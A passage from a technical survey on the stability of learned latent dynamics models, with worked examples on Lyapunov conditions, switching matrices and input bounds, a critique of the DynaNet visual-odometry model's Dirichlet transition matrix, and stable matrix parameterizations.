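The product z₁z₂ can be treated as z₁ with coefficient z₂ or as z₂ with coefficient z₁. The first choice gives a matrix A₁ with rows (0.5 + z₂, 0) and (0, 0.5), and the second gives A₂ with rows (0.5, z₁) and (0, 0.5). At z = (1, 1), both predict (1.5, 0.5), but A₁ has an eigenvalue of 1.5 while both eigenvalues of A₂ are 0.5. Çimen points out that αA₁ + (1 − α)A₂ is also a valid choice for any α. At this state it has an eigenvalue of 0.5 + α, so changing α can give that eigenvalue any value without changing the prediction.

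The eigenvalues of A(z) at a single state are a poor guide to the motion. Training on prediction error alone does not determine them, because the loss depends only on the product A(z)z, which different matrices can share. When engineers design a controller from A(z), the choice of matrix can significantly affect the accuracy of the solution, as Saluzzi (2025) notes in *The State-Dependent Riccati Equation in Nonlinear Optimal Control*.

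The equilibrium z = 0 is an exception because every continuous choice of A(z) equals the Jacobian of f there. If A(0) is Schur-stable, rollouts that start close enough to zero converge to it, but this condition alone does not determine how close they must start.

Matrix norms are more informative than eigenvalues here. The spectral norm ‖A‖ is the largest factor by which A stretches a vector. Since A(z) must map z to f(z), its spectral norm is at least |f(z)|/|z|. In the example, f(1, 1) is 1.12 times as long as (1, 1), so every valid matrix at that state has a spectral norm of at least 1.12. The matrix f(z)zᵀ/|z|², which Liang and Lin single out for having the smallest entries overall, attains this minimum.

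### Proving stability for a fixed matrix

A constant matrix A with rows (0.9, 0.5) and (0, 0.8) has eigenvalues 0.9 and 0.8, so it is Schur-stable. However, its largest row sum is 1.4, and it maps (1, 1) to (1.4, 0.8). Under repeated multiplication by A, the first coordinate rises to 1.90 at the fifth step before it decays.

A suitable Lyapunov function is the total squared length of the whole rollout from z:

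V(z) = |z|² + |Az|² + |A²z|² + … = zᵀPz.

Moving one step along the rollout removes the first term of the sum, so V(Az) − V(z) = −|z|². In matrix form, this is the discrete Lyapunov equation

AᵀPA − P = −I.

Let P have rows (p, q) and (q, r). The equation then becomes three ordinary ones:

0.81p − p = −1, so p = 5.26;

0.45p + 0.72q − q = 0, so q = 8.46;

0.25p + 0.8q + 0.64r − r = −1, so r = 25.2.

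P is positive definite because p and pr − q² are both positive. In the step from (1, 1) to (1.4, 0.8), the length of the state rises from 1.41 to 1.61, but V falls from 47.4 to 45.4. The drop of 2 equals |z|² at the start of the step.

The solution also yields an explicit bound. The eigenvalues of P are about 2.16 and 28.3, so V lies between 2.16|z|² and 28.3|z|². Each step lowers V by |z|², which is at least 1/28.3 of V, or 3.5%. Therefore

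|z(t)| ≤ 3.6 × 0.982ᵗ |z(0)|.

This is correct but loose. It guarantees that any starting state shrinks by 90% within 200 steps, when 38 steps are in fact enough.

Checking a given matrix thus requires only solving linear equations. Learning a stable matrix is harder. Manek and Kolter (2020), in *Learning Stable Deep Dynamics Models*, explain that, in continuous time, the stability constraint is convex in A for fixed P and in P for fixed A, but not in both together. An optimizer that adjusts both at once may therefore stop at a poor solution.

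### Stable matrices can combine into an unstable rollout

Let S₁ have rows (0.5, 2) and (0, 0.5), and let S₂ have rows (0.5, 0) and (2, 0.5). All their eigenvalues are 0.5, so a rollout that uses only one of them decays quickly. Applying S₁ and then S₂ multiplies the state by

S₂S₁, with rows (0.25, 1) and (1, 4.25).

The eigenvalues of this product are about 4.49 and 0.014. A state along the eigenvector for the larger eigenvalue, such as (0.236, 1), goes to (2.118, 0.5) and then to (1.059, 4.486). It grows by a factor of 4.49 every two steps and by a factor of about 1,800 over ten steps.

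S₁ adds twice the second coordinate to the first, and S₂ adds twice the first to the second. With S₁ alone, the second coordinate halves at each step, so the amount added to the first shrinks. When the matrices alternate, each coordinate is halved at one step and then increased at the next by twice the other coordinate.

A state-dependent model can produce this alternation without an outside signal. Suppose A(z) = S₁ when |z₂| > |z₁| and S₂ otherwise. Starting from (0.236, 1), the model applies S₁, which makes the first coordinate larger than the second, so it applies S₂ next, and the two keep alternating. The rollout diverges even though A(z) is Schur-stable at every state. Liang and Lin similarly warn that in continuous time, a matrix that is Hurwitz-stable at every state does not guarantee global stability.

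Stability also depends on how fast the matrices switch. If each matrix stays in use for at least five steps before the other replaces it, the state shrinks by at least 37% over each such period, so the rollout decays. A network that changes A(t) slowly may therefore be stable even if switching rapidly between the same matrices would make it unstable. To guarantee stability this way, an engineer would have to limit how fast the network can change A(t).

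### One Lyapunov function for every step

A guarantee for arbitrary switching follows if a single Lyapunov function works for every matrix that the network can produce. For V(z) = zᵀPz, this means that one positive definite P and one positive ε satisfy

A(t)ᵀPA(t) − P ≤ −εI

for all of them. V then falls at every step, whichever matrix comes next. No such P exists for S₁ and S₂, since their alternation diverges.

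This is a norm condition in different coordinates. If √(zᵀPz) measures the length of z, the inequality makes each matrix shrink every vector by at least a fixed proportion. More generally, any norm will do if

‖A(t)‖ ≤ g at every step, with g below 1.

It follows that |z(t)| ≤ gᵗ|z(0)|. Drgoňa and colleagues use the spectral norm, and Chen, Lu and colleagues use the largest row sum of absolute values. The norm must be the same at every step. Each Schur-stable matrix shrinks vectors in some norm, but that norm can differ between matrices, and a step that shrinks the state in one norm may enlarge it in another.

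Suppose z₁ is a scaled lateral velocity, z₂ is a scaled yaw rate, and the network chooses only how strongly the second affects the first:

A(t) has rows (0.9, c(t)) and (0, 0.8), with c(t) anywhere between −0.5 and 0.5.

The spectral norm can reach 1.14 in ordinary coordinates, so the simplest test, which requires a norm below 1, cannot establish stability. But V = z₁² + 10z₂² decreases at every step for every allowed c. Each step multiplies √V, a weighted length of the state, by at most 0.947, even if the network reverses the sign of c every time.

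Checking the two extreme values of c is enough, because every matrix in between is a weighted average of those two, and the norm of a weighted average never exceeds the larger of the two norms. For the same reason, if a network blends a fixed set of transition matrices with non-negative weights that sum to one, only the matrices in that set need checking.

These results apply to matrices that depend on the state as well as those that depend on time. Along any rollout, A(z(t)) is a sequence of matrices, and *Exponential Stability and Stabilization of Extended Linearizations* (2016) uses this observation to adapt proofs for time-varying systems. However, the condition must also hold for sequences that the model never generates, so a stable model can fail to meet it.

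### Bounding the response to inputs

With commands u(t), the model becomes

z(t+1) = A(t)z(t) + B(t)u(t).

Suppose that ‖A(t)‖ ≤ g with g below 1, that ‖B(t)‖ ≤ b, and that |u(t)| ≤ U at every step. Then |z(t+1)| ≤ g|z(t)| + bU, and summing the same kind of series as for the earlier scalar system gives

|z(t)| ≤ gᵗ|z(0)| + bU/(1 − g).

With g = 0.9, b = 0.5, U = 1 and an initial state of length 20, the bound on the state's length is 12.0 after ten steps and 5.1 after fifty, and approaches 5. With a linear decoder y = Cz, the output's length is at most ‖C‖ times this bound, so the model is BIBO stable. The inequality also has the form of input-to-state stability (ISS), with a gain of b/(1 − g).

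The proof does not depend on how the network computes A(t). If a camera fails and sends noise, the matrices may be badly wrong, but the limit still holds as long as they satisfy the norm condition. The encoder affects the limit only through the size of the initial state.

The bound can be much larger than any state the model reaches. In the lateral-velocity example, if the steering adds at most 0.2 to the yaw-rate coordinate at each step, that coordinate can reach 0.2/(1 − 0.8) = 1 from rest, and the lateral-velocity coordinate can then reach 0.5/(1 − 0.9) = 5. The general formula, with lengths measured by √V, gives a limit of 12. A planner that used 12 as a safety margin would reject many manoeuvres unnecessarily.

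The fixed limit g is also essential. Take a scalar model with A(t) = (t + 1)/(t + 2), which is below 1 at every step. Without inputs, the state decays as 1/(t + 1), so the model is asymptotically stable. With a constant input of 1, the state grows without limit because A(t) approaches 1, reaching about 51 after 100 steps from zero. Chen, Lu and colleagues write as if asymptotic stability and BIBO stability were the same property. Asymptotic stability implies BIBO stability when the matrix is constant, but it may not when the matrix changes.

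Biases act like persistent inputs. Drgoňa and colleagues prove that if ‖A\*(z)‖ is below 1 throughout a region, a step from any state z in that region increases the state's length by at most |b\*(z)|. They call such a system dissipative, with the length of the state as its stored energy and the bias as the energy supplied. Keeping ‖A\*(z)‖ below 1 is not enough to keep the state bounded. With A\*(z) = 1 − 0.5/(1 + |z|) and b\* = 1, ‖A\*(z)‖ is always below 1, yet a positive state rises by more than 0.5 at every step. If ‖A\*(z)‖ never exceeds 0.9, however, a bias of 0.5 can hold the state at most 0.5/(1 − 0.9) = 5 from zero. Drgoňa and colleagues derive the same formula for the equilibrium, |b\*|/(1 − ‖A\*‖).

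A Lyapunov-type matrix P can also account for inputs directly. *Learning Dissipative Dynamics with Dissipativity-by-Construction Discrete-Time Neural Networks* (2026) gives a matrix inequality for a multilayer network with inputs. If one positive definite P satisfies it, the network is dissipative with respect to a chosen quadratic measure of the energy exchanged through its inputs and outputs.

### Why stable predictions can still jump

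Chen, Lu and colleagues justify the stability requirement by saying that it prevents abrupt changes in predictions when the inputs change slightly. This is right for a linear model with a constant matrix, but not necessarily for a linear-like model, because a change in the input can also change the matrix.

Let z be the original rollout and z\* the perturbed one, with matrices A and A\* at the current step. (Here A\* is just the second rollout's matrix.) Without additive inputs, the next gap between them is

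Az − A\*z\* = A(z − z\*) + (A − A\*)z\*.

The norm condition shrinks the first term. For A − A\*, it guarantees only a norm of at most 2g, so the second term can be large even when z and z\* are almost equal.

In a scalar model with A = 0.9 for z above 1 and A = −0.9 otherwise, the norm of A is always 0.9, so every rollout decays at the same rate. But the model maps 1.001 to 0.901 and 0.999 to −0.899, so one step magnifies a gap of 0.002 by a factor of 900. A slight change in steering that moves the state from 0.999 to 1.001 would change the next prediction just as much.

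In this example the gap later closes, because both rollouts decay to zero. With a constant input of 0.5, the gap becomes permanent. The rollout from 1.001 keeps the coefficient 0.9 and rises towards 0.5/(1 − 0.9) = 5. The rollout from 0.999 keeps the coefficient −0.9 and settles at 0.5/(1 + 0.9) ≈ 0.26. Both stay within the bound derived above, whose long-run limit is 5.

Control engineers ran into the same problem with linear parameter-varying models, whose matrices depend on a measured quantity ρ. In *Pitfalls of Guaranteeing Asymptotic Stability in LPV Control of Nonlinear Systems*, Koelewijn, Sales Mazzoccante and colleagues (2020) study the system ẋ = −x − x³ + u, rewritten as ẋ = −(1 + ρ)x + u with ρ = x². Their controller passed the standard gain test for all ρ between 0 and 9. In simulations with a target of 0.5, the output settled at the target under weak constant disturbances, but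 oscillated around it indefinitely when the disturbance was −7 or −8, even though ρ stayed within the tested range.

Koelewijn and colleagues trace the failure to a Lyapunov function centred on zero. Moving it to another equilibrium adds a term that vanishes only when the matrices take their equilibrium values. They eventually do so if ρ is an independent signal that settles, but if ρ depends on the state, neither may ever settle. For a car model, driving steadily around a bend is such an equilibrium, so a proof centred on straight driving does not show that the prediction settles in the bend. *Linear Parameter-Varying Control of Nonlinear Systems based on Incremental Stability* (2019) credits Fromion and colleagues with pointing out, around 2000, that these tasks require an incremental gain condition.

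### How smooth the matrix must be

To control the extra term, the matrix must change gradually with everything it depends on. Suppose A depends on both the state and the input, with

‖A(z, u) − A(z\*, u\*)‖ ≤ L₁|z − z\*| + L₂|u − u\*|,

and suppose B is constant, with norm at most b. Let R bound the size of the perturbed state z\*. The gap then obeys

next gap ≤ (g + L₁R) × current gap + (b + L₂R) × |u − u\*|.

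If g + L₁R is below 1, the model is incrementally ISS on the region where these limits hold. If the inputs never differ by more than δ, the gap eventually falls to at most

(b + L₂R)δ/(1 − g − L₁R).

With g = 0.9, b = 0.5, R = 5, L₁ = 0.01 and L₂ = 0.1, this limit is 20δ, so an input change of 0.01 eventually moves the state by at most 0.2. If the matrix were constant, the limit would be 5δ.

The condition tightly limits the state dependence that makes the model nonlinear. With g = 0.9 and R = 5, L₁ must be below 0.02, so a scalar coefficient can vary by less than 0.2 as the state moves from −5 to 5. Reducing g allows more variation, but it also makes the effect of past states decay faster in the model, which may not match the vehicle.

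Testing the Jacobian of f directly is less restrictive than the smoothness condition. When A depends on the state, the Jacobian is A(z) plus a term from the change in A(z), and the two can partly cancel. For example, the network z(t+1) = tanh(0.9z(t)) has A(z) = tanh(0.9z)/z, which changes by up to 0.28 per unit of z. With g = 0.9 and R = 1, g + L₁R is 1.18, so the smoothness condition fails. But the slope of tanh(0.9z) never exceeds 0.9, so each step shrinks the distance between any two rollouts by at least 10%.

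## DynaNet: a driving model with a randomly drawn stable transition matrix

DynaNet is a linear-like model that estimates and predicts a car's motion from camera images. At every step, it draws its transition matrix at random from a distribution meant to contain only stable matrices. Chen, Lu and colleagues presented it at a workshop in 2019 and published a longer version, with a stability proof, in a journal in December 2021. The proof has a gap that is easy to close. A bigger problem is that the latent state in the published equations shrinks almost to zero in a single step unless new observations restore it.

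### From a pair of images to a change of pose

The main task is visual odometry, which estimates how far the car moved and turned between successive images and adds these changes up into a path. An encoder takes two consecutive images, each 640 by 192 pixels, and computes a vector a of 128 features and a noise level for each feature. According to the paper's text, a ReLU and a tiny added number keep the features positive, but the layer table in the appendix shows the ReLU only on the noise levels.

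DynaNet draws the entries of its transition matrix A from a Dirichlet distribution, which produces random positive numbers that sum to 1. An LSTM receives the previous latent state and outputs the distribution's parameters, called concentrations. The average value of each number is its concentration divided by the sum of all the concentrations. For example, concentrations of 2, 1 and 1 give averages of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. Multiplying all three concentrations by 100 keeps these averages but makes the draws vary much less.

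A Kalman filter then combines the model's prediction with the new observation. It tracks the latent state z and a covariance matrix Σ, which describes the uncertainty in z. The prediction step is

z⁻ = Az and Σ⁻ = AΣAᵀ + Q,

where Q is the uncertainty that the step itself adds. The update step is

z = z⁻ + K(a − Hz⁻), with K = Σ⁻Hᵀ(HΣ⁻Hᵀ + R)⁻¹.

R holds the encoder's noise levels. H selects the latent features that the working sensors observe, and is the identity matrix when all sensors work. The gain K determines how much the observation changes the state.

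Suppose there is one feature, with z = 1, Σ = 0.5, A = 0.9 and Q = 0.1. The filter predicts 0.9 with variance 0.505. If the encoder outputs a measurement of 1.2 with R = 0.3, the gain is 0.505/0.805 = 0.63 and the new state is 0.9 + 0.63 × 0.3 = 1.09. DynaNet learns to produce Q and R, which an engineer tunes by hand in a classical Kalman filter.

A final linear layer turns z into six numbers, three for translation and three for rotation. The training loss compares the true motion with two outputs, one computed after the update and one from the prediction alone, so the transition has to help estimate motion even without a new image. Chen and colleagues also trained an unconstrained variant, in which the LSTM outputs A directly.

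### Where the Dirichlet matrix comes from

For the stability of Dirichlet matrices, Chen and colleagues cite *Learning Stable Stochastic Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (Umlauft and Hirche, 2017), which studies linear-like models with a random A. Its general stability condition is that a quadratic Lyapunov function falls on average by at least a fixed proportion at every step. For a single state variable, this means the square of A's mean plus A's variance must stay below some fixed number less than 1. If A has mean 0.9 and standard deviation 0.5, the sum is 0.81 + 0.25 = 1.06, so the condition fails. The average state shrinks by 10% per step, but the state's mean square grows by 6%.

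A proof about the mean prediction is therefore not enough for a random model. Umlauft and Hirche used recorded hand movements to compare their model with an earlier method that guarantees convergence only for the mean. Whole trajectories sampled from the earlier method oscillated around the target without settling.

DynaNet's Dirichlet model makes every possible draw of the transition matrix A shrink the state. For a state with d variables, it draws d + 1 positive shares that sum to 1 for each row of A, uses the first d as the row and discards the last. With d = 2, a draw of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 gives the row (0.6, 0.3), whose sum is 0.9. Since the discarded share is always positive, every row sum is below 1.

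Umlauft and Hirche point out that this construction can represent only positive systems, whose variables never fall below zero. They tested it on a simulated chemical reactor with two such variables, fluid level and temperature. Its error with random draws, measured as the area between predicted and true trajectories, was 165. The error was 177 for a Gaussian process model, which failed to converge to the right point, and 364 for the mean-stable method.

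A car's lateral velocity changes sign, so it does not fit this class directly. DynaNet instead applies the construction to latent features, and its final layer can produce a negative velocity by subtracting one positive feature from another.

### The proof

DynaNet differs from Umlauft and Hirche's model in how it divides the shares among the entries of the transition matrix A. In the published proof, all d² entries come from one draw and sum to 1. Every entry is positive, so each row sums to less than 1.

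The rest is the earlier norm argument, with |z| as the largest entry of z in size and ‖A‖ as the largest row sum of A. Over M steps,

|z(t+M)| ≤ ‖A(t+M−1)‖ × … × ‖A(t)‖ × |z(t)| ≤ g^M |z(t)|,

where g is the largest of the M norms. Chen and colleagues let M go to infinity and conclude that the state goes to zero with probability one.

With two features, the drawn matrix A could have rows (0.5, 0.2) and (0.1, 0.2), which sum to 0.7 and 0.3 respectively. Applying A twice takes the state (1, 1) to (0.7, 0.3) and then to (0.41, 0.13).

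The proof requires that the shares are divided over the whole matrix, or that one share in each row is discarded. If each row were a complete Dirichlet draw, it would sum to 1, and a state with all its entries equal would never change.

### Closing the gap in the proof

The last step of the proof fails because g can change with M. Even if every norm is below 1, the norms can approach 1 so quickly that their product does not go to zero. For example, the product of 1 − 1/4, 1 − 1/9, 1 − 1/16 and so on approaches 1/2.

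With matrices of DynaNet's form, the state may never decay to zero even though each matrix is stable. Suppose the top-left entry of A is 1 − 1/(k+1)² at step k (3/4, 8/9, 15/16 and so on), and the remainder is spread over the other entries. At every step the entries are all positive and sum to 1, yet if the state's features all start positive, the first never falls below half its starting value. Umlauft and Hirche's proof for their Dirichlet model has the same gap, although their general condition avoids it by requiring one rate of decrease for all states.

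The argument becomes valid if the concentrations always lie between two fixed positive numbers. Some g below 1 then bounds the average of ‖A‖ at every step, whatever happened before. The average size of the state therefore falls at least as fast as gᵗ, so the state converges to zero with probability one. For two features with all four concentrations equal to 1, the average of ‖A‖ is 0.69.

The architecture already has most of what the repair requires. An LSTM's hidden outputs lie between −1 and 1, so the fixed layers that follow it put an upper bound on the concentrations. A ReLU can output zero, and the Dirichlet distribution is undefined for a concentration of zero, so a working implementation needs a positive floor anyway. Chen and colleagues also add a little Gaussian noise, which an engineer would have to clip. The claim about decay is correct once the model includes the floor and the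 clipping.

### What happens when observations enter

The proof covers a latent state that receives no observations, so it does not establish BIBO stability. With observations and H equal to the identity, one full step is

z(t+1) = (I − K)A z(t) + K a(t+1),

so both the gain and the encoder's features affect the result.

Judging by the layer table, the state does seem to stay bounded here, though for a reason the proof does not use. The equations define A as a full matrix, but the table lists only 128 numbers each for A, Σ, Q and R, which would fit diagonal matrices. If they are diagonal, each gain lies between 0 and 1, and the update is a weighted average of the predicted and observed values of each feature. Since A never enlarges |z|, the latent state can't exceed the larger of its starting size and the largest feature the encoder has produced. This argument fails with full covariance matrices,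 because the update mixes features and can push one of them away from its observed value.

Once the encoder's weights are fixed, its features have a limited range because pixel values do, but nothing in the training keeps that range small. The proof also doesn't limit how much a slight change in an image can change the features.

The LSTM can also make predictions sensitive because a small change in the latent state may change the concentrations a lot, and with them the matrix. Predictions can then jump, as in the linear-like examples above. Even two runs from the same state differ if the model draws different matrices. In the two-feature case with all concentrations at 1, the first feature after state (1, 1) has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.22. A planner comparing two steering commands could reuse the same random numbers for both, but this removes the variation only as long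 as the two rollouts have the same concentrations.

### How quickly the latent state fades

The entries of A sum to 1 across the whole matrix, but Chen and colleagues do not work out what this implies. With 128 latent features, the average row sum is 1/128, or about 0.008. If every feature starts at 1, their average after one step without observations is therefore 1/128, whichever matrix the model draws. If all the entries are equal, every feature is 1/128 after one such step and 1/16,384 after two.

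Umlauft and Hirche's row-by-row construction would behave very differently at this size. With equal concentrations, its average row sum would be 128/129, or 0.992, and the average state would take 89 steps to halve, which is about nine seconds at ten images a second.

The fading also means that the Kalman filter hardly averages over time. In the earlier one-feature example, replacing A = 0.9 with A = 1/128 lowers the prediction from 0.9 to 0.008 and the updated state from 1.09 to 0.31. The current observation's share of that state rises from 69% to 98%. The filter can still do odometry, because each pair of images already shows the motion between them.

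Without images, the final layer receives a latent state close to zero and outputs little more than its own constants. The model would then predict the same motion for a car in a traffic jam as for one on a motorway. An unequal draw can keep a single feature from shrinking to near zero, but at most one row sum can exceed one half. If the LSTM gives 99% of the total to one diagonal entry, that feature keeps at least 90% of its value over ten steps, while the other 127 rows share the remaining 1%.

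### Results on recorded drives

Chen and colleagues tested DynaNet on KITTI, a public collection of drives recorded with car-mounted cameras. They trained on sequences 00 to 08, cut into 20,373 clips of five images, and tested on sequences 09 and 10. For camera-only odometry, they compared DynaNet with DeepVO, which has the same encoder and output layer but a two-layer LSTM between them. With inertial data, which record the car's acceleration and rotation, they compared it with VINet, which is also based on an LSTM. The table gives the average translation drift over stretches of 100 to 800 m, as a percentage of distance.

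| Sensors and model | Sequence 09 | Sequence 10 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera: DeepVO | 8.01 | 8.53 | 8.27 |
| Camera: DynaNet, unconstrained | 6.43 | 8.35 | 7.39 |
| Camera: DynaNet, Dirichlet | 4.97 | 9.08 | 7.03 |
| Camera and inertial: VINet | 3.89 | 8.99 | 6.44 |
| Camera and inertial: DynaNet, unconstrained | 5.45 | 5.49 | 5.47 |
| Camera and inertial: DynaNet, Dirichlet | 4.13 | 7.03 | 5.58 |

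With the camera alone, the Dirichlet variant has the lowest average drift, but it is the worst of these three models on sequence 10. With inertial data, the unconstrained variant is slightly better on average. Two test sequences are too few to establish differences this small, particularly since the results also depend on when training stops. Chen and colleagues show a path on sequence 09 from epoch 89, which they call well fitted, and one with larger drift from epoch 90, which they call overfitted.

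In the experiment that comes closest to testing stability, each model received five images and then predicted the car's relative positions for the next five or ten steps, up to one second ahead, without further images. The errors are root-mean-square values in centimetres.

| Model | 5 steps | 10 steps | Growth factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-layer LSTM | 16.8 | 23.4 | 1.39 |
| Two-layer LSTM | 11.0 | 17.7 | 1.61 |
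| DynaNet, unconstrained | 10.8 | 16.3 | 1.51 |
| DynaNet, Dirichlet | 8.69 | 13.5 | 1.55 |

Chen and colleagues attribute the Dirichlet variant's lower error to its stability. If stability were the reason, the error should grow more slowly with the horizon than the unconstrained variant's, but both grow by about the same factor. The Dirichlet variant's error is already lower after five steps. This advantage does not extend to rotation. In an early version of the paper, the ten-step rotation error is 0.49° for the Dirichlet variant and 0.47° for the unconstrained one.

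These errors also seem inconsistent with a latent state that vanishes. At ten images a second, a car moves 0.5 m between images at 5 m/s and 1 m at 10 m/s. If the test mixed these two speeds equally, a model that always guessed the same distance would have an error of at least 25 cm, almost twice the measured 13.5 cm. So unless speeds in the test hardly varied, the trained model must have retained some information about speed. Perhaps the LSTM put nearly all of the total on one feature, or the code divides the shares differently from the published equations.

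In the tests with missing sensors, DynaNet achieved most of its improvement over the LSTM without any stability constraint. After five steps with neither camera nor inertial data, the error was 21.2 cm for the two-layer LSTM, 13.0 cm for the unconstrained variant and 12.3 cm for the Dirichlet variant. When one sensor remained, the unconstrained variant had a lower error than the Dirichlet variant: 6.27 against 6.40 cm with only the camera, and 11.3 against 12.3 cm with only inertial data. Most of the gain probably comes from the linear-like structure and the Kalman filter.

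The 2019 workshop paper also compares the models on a simulated pendulum driven by a known torque. Chen and colleagues gave the models two small images and had them predict the next 13 from the torque alone. Both variants matched 92.3% of the pixels.

Chen and colleagues also tested whether the Kalman gain could warn of sensor failure. They blanked out a growing part of the image in 113 clips from sequence 09, until the whole image was blank. As the images degraded, the learned observation noise rose and the gain fell, although the training data contained no images damaged in this way. The fall was modest, with the norm of the gain matrix staying between about 4.7 and 5.9 in the journal version's plot. If the matrix is diagonal, this corresponds to a typical gain of 0.42 to 0.52 per feature, so even a blank image moved the latent state a good part of the way towards whatever the encoder computed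 from it.

None of these experiments measures stability. Chen and colleagues report no row sums from the trained model, no test of how fast its latent state decays and no comparison of its predictions from slightly different images. The unconstrained variant may also have learned stable matrices, in which case the experiments compare two stable models. In their conclusion, Chen and colleagues leave comparing the robustness of stable and unstable learned models to future work.

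### Later work on stable random models

Later researchers have sought less restrictive ways to make a random model stable. *Almost Surely Stable Deep Dynamics* (2021) criticizes Umlauft and Hirche's approach for allowing only quadratic Lyapunov functions. This objection applies to Umlauft and Hirche's general condition, while the Dirichlet models are limited by their positive entries and small row sums. *ImitationFlow* (Urain, Ginesi and colleagues, 2020) learns globally stable random motion in continuous time from demonstrated trajectories. It uses normalizing flows, which are invertible neural networks, to turn a simple stable system into one that follows complicated paths and is still stable. Such a model doesn't need positive features or a matrix whose entries share a fixed total.

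## Building latent transition matrices that cannot be unstable

DynaNet's transition matrix is stable because its entries are positive and add up to a fixed total, but these constraints exclude most other stable matrices. Less restrictive models use formulas that turn any set of numbers into a stable matrix, and some of these formulas can produce every stable matrix. An optimizer can adjust the numbers freely while the matrix stays stable throughout training. Most of this work concerns a single constant matrix. If a network instead produces a new matrix at every step, only some of the formulas still guarantee that rollouts decay.

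### Koopman models

A Koopman model uses a constant matrix to predict nonlinear motion, by adding variables to the state. Take the system

x₁(t+1) = 0.9x₁(t) and x₂(t+1) = 0.5x₂(t) + x₁(t)².

The x₁² term makes the system nonlinear. But x₁² is multiplied by 0.81 at each step, so with z = (x₁, x₂, x₁²) the system becomes z(t+1) = Az(t), where A has rows (0.9, 0, 0), (0, 0.5, 1) and (0, 0, 0.81). The eigenvalues of A are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.81, so A is Schur-stable.

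A Koopman model needs an encoder φ with φ(f(x)) = Aφ(x) and a decoder that recovers x from φ(x). It is named after the Koopman operator, which turns a function φ(x) of the state into φ(f(x)), its value one step later. The operator is linear even when f is not, but it usually acts on an infinite-dimensional space of functions, so a learned model approximates it with a finite matrix A.

Keeping A constant removes one cause of sudden jumps. If the model adds commands through a constant matrix B, a small change in the commands produces a proportional change in the latent state. The encoder and decoder can still magnify differences, however.

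In *Learning Stable Koopman Embeddings*, Fan, Yi and colleagues (2021) claimed that these models can represent every contracting system whose f has a continuous inverse, within any bounded region that trajectories do not leave. Their fuller proof, in *Learning Stable Koopman Embeddings for Identification and Control* (2024), adds growth conditions, one of which keeps the spectral norm of the Jacobian below 1. This condition is not necessary, because the earlier matrix with rows (0.9, 0.5) and (0, 0.8) has a norm of 1.14 and yet needs no encoder. The proof needs no more latent variables than the system has states, but extra ones can make the encoder easier to learn.

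### Why stable matrices are awkward to optimize over

Schur-stable matrices do not form a convex set, because the straight line between two of them can pass through unstable matrices. The earlier matrices S₁, with rows (0.5, 2) and (0, 0.5), and S₂, with rows (0.5, 0) and (2, 0.5), have all their eigenvalues at 0.5. Their average has rows (0.5, 1) and (1, 0.5), and its eigenvalues are 1.5 and −0.5. Every matrix on the line from S₁ to S₂ is unstable except those in roughly the first and last 7%, so an optimizer that moves straight from S₁ to S₂ has to leave the stable set.

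A small change in a matrix can also cause a much larger change in its eigenvalues. Replacing the zero in S₁ with 0.0001 moves the eigenvalues from 0.5 to about 0.514 and 0.486, a shift 141 times as large as the change. This ratio grows without limit as the change shrinks towards zero. Training that follows the gradient of the largest eigenvalue can therefore take erratic steps.

### Penalties and projections

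The simplest remedy is to add a penalty to the training loss when the magnitude of the largest eigenvalue exceeds, say, 0.99. Training trades this penalty off against prediction error, so it may stop at a slightly unstable matrix. If the matrix is constant, computing its eigenvalues after training shows whether it is stable. When a network generates the matrices, however, the penalty covers only those that arise in training, just as a Lyapunov penalty covers only the sampled states.

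A penalty based on Gershgorin's theorem avoids computing eigenvalues. Each row of the matrix defines a disc centred on the diagonal entry, with a radius equal to the sum of the absolute values of the row's other entries. Every eigenvalue lies in at least one of these discs, so the loss penalizes any disc that extends beyond the unit circle.

A disc lies inside the unit circle exactly when the absolute values in its row sum to less than 1. The penalty is therefore zero only when the matrix meets the earlier norm condition for row sums. That condition also guarantees stability when the matrix changes from step to step, provided every row sum stays below a fixed limit under 1. But the penalty discourages many stable matrices, such as the earlier one with rows (0.9, 0.5) and (0, 0.8), whose first disc reaches 1.4.

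Projection lets each training step go where it likes and then moves the result back into the allowed set. Beckers, Drgoňa and Nghiem (2026), in *∂CBDs*, demonstrate this on the loop

y(t+1) = (1.02 − κ)y(t) + w(t), with |w(t)| at most 0.1,

where κ is a feedback gain. After each update, they clamp κ so that |1.02 − κ| is at most 1 − m for a chosen margin m. The disturbance w can then keep y at most 0.1/m from zero in the long run, which is 1 for m = 0.1. They compare the output with a limit of 0.1, but this limit follows only if κ = 1.02, which cancels the old state completely.

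For a full matrix, projection is harder because a nonconvex set can have several nearest points, or poor points where the search gets stuck. A method called SOC, which Fan and colleagues use as a comparison, writes the matrix as

A = S⁻¹OCS.

S changes coordinates, O is orthogonal, so it preserves lengths, and C is a symmetric matrix with eigenvalues between 0 and 1. Projection restores these properties after an update, for example by clipping the eigenvalues of C. SOC allows an eigenvalue of exactly 1, so it guarantees only marginal stability. If C is the identity, A can rotate the state forever without shrinking it. In reported tests, SOC often settled at poor solutions.

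### A formula that produces every stable matrix

Fan and colleagues need neither a penalty nor a projection. For one latent variable, their formula starts with a symmetric matrix that has rows (p, q) and (q, r) and is positive definite, which means that p and r are positive and q² < pr. The transition coefficient is

a = 2q/(p + r).

The square root of pr is never larger than the average of p and r, so |q| < √(pr) ≤ (p + r)/2, and a lies between −1 and 1. The formula can also produce every value in that range, since setting p = r = 1 and q = a gives a.

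To make the matrix positive definite, Fan and colleagues compute it as LLᵀ + εI, where L is any square matrix and ε is a small positive number. If L has rows (3, 0) and (4, 0) and ε = 0.1, then p = 9.1, q = 12 and r = 16.1, so a = 24/25.2 = 0.952. However gradient descent changes L, a stays strictly between −1 and 1.

For N latent variables, M = LLᵀ + εI is a 2N × 2N matrix. Cutting it into four N × N blocks gives

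A = 2(M₁₁ + M₂₂ + R − Rᵀ)⁻¹M₂₁,

where R is any N × N matrix. To see why A is stable, let E be half the sum in brackets, so that M₂₁ = EA and E + Eᵀ = M₁₁ + M₂₂. In the next two lines, an inequality between matrices means that the difference is positive definite, or possibly zero in some directions where the sign is ≥. Since M is positive definite,

M₁₁ > M₂₁ᵀM₂₂⁻¹M₂₁.

Expanding (E − M₂₂)ᵀM₂₂⁻¹(E − M₂₂) ≥ 0 also gives

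EᵀM₂₂⁻¹E ≥ E + Eᵀ − M₂₂ = M₁₁.

With W = EᵀM₂₂⁻¹E, the two lines give W > AᵀWA. The function V(z) = zᵀWz therefore falls at every step, so the formula produces a Lyapunov function along with the matrix.

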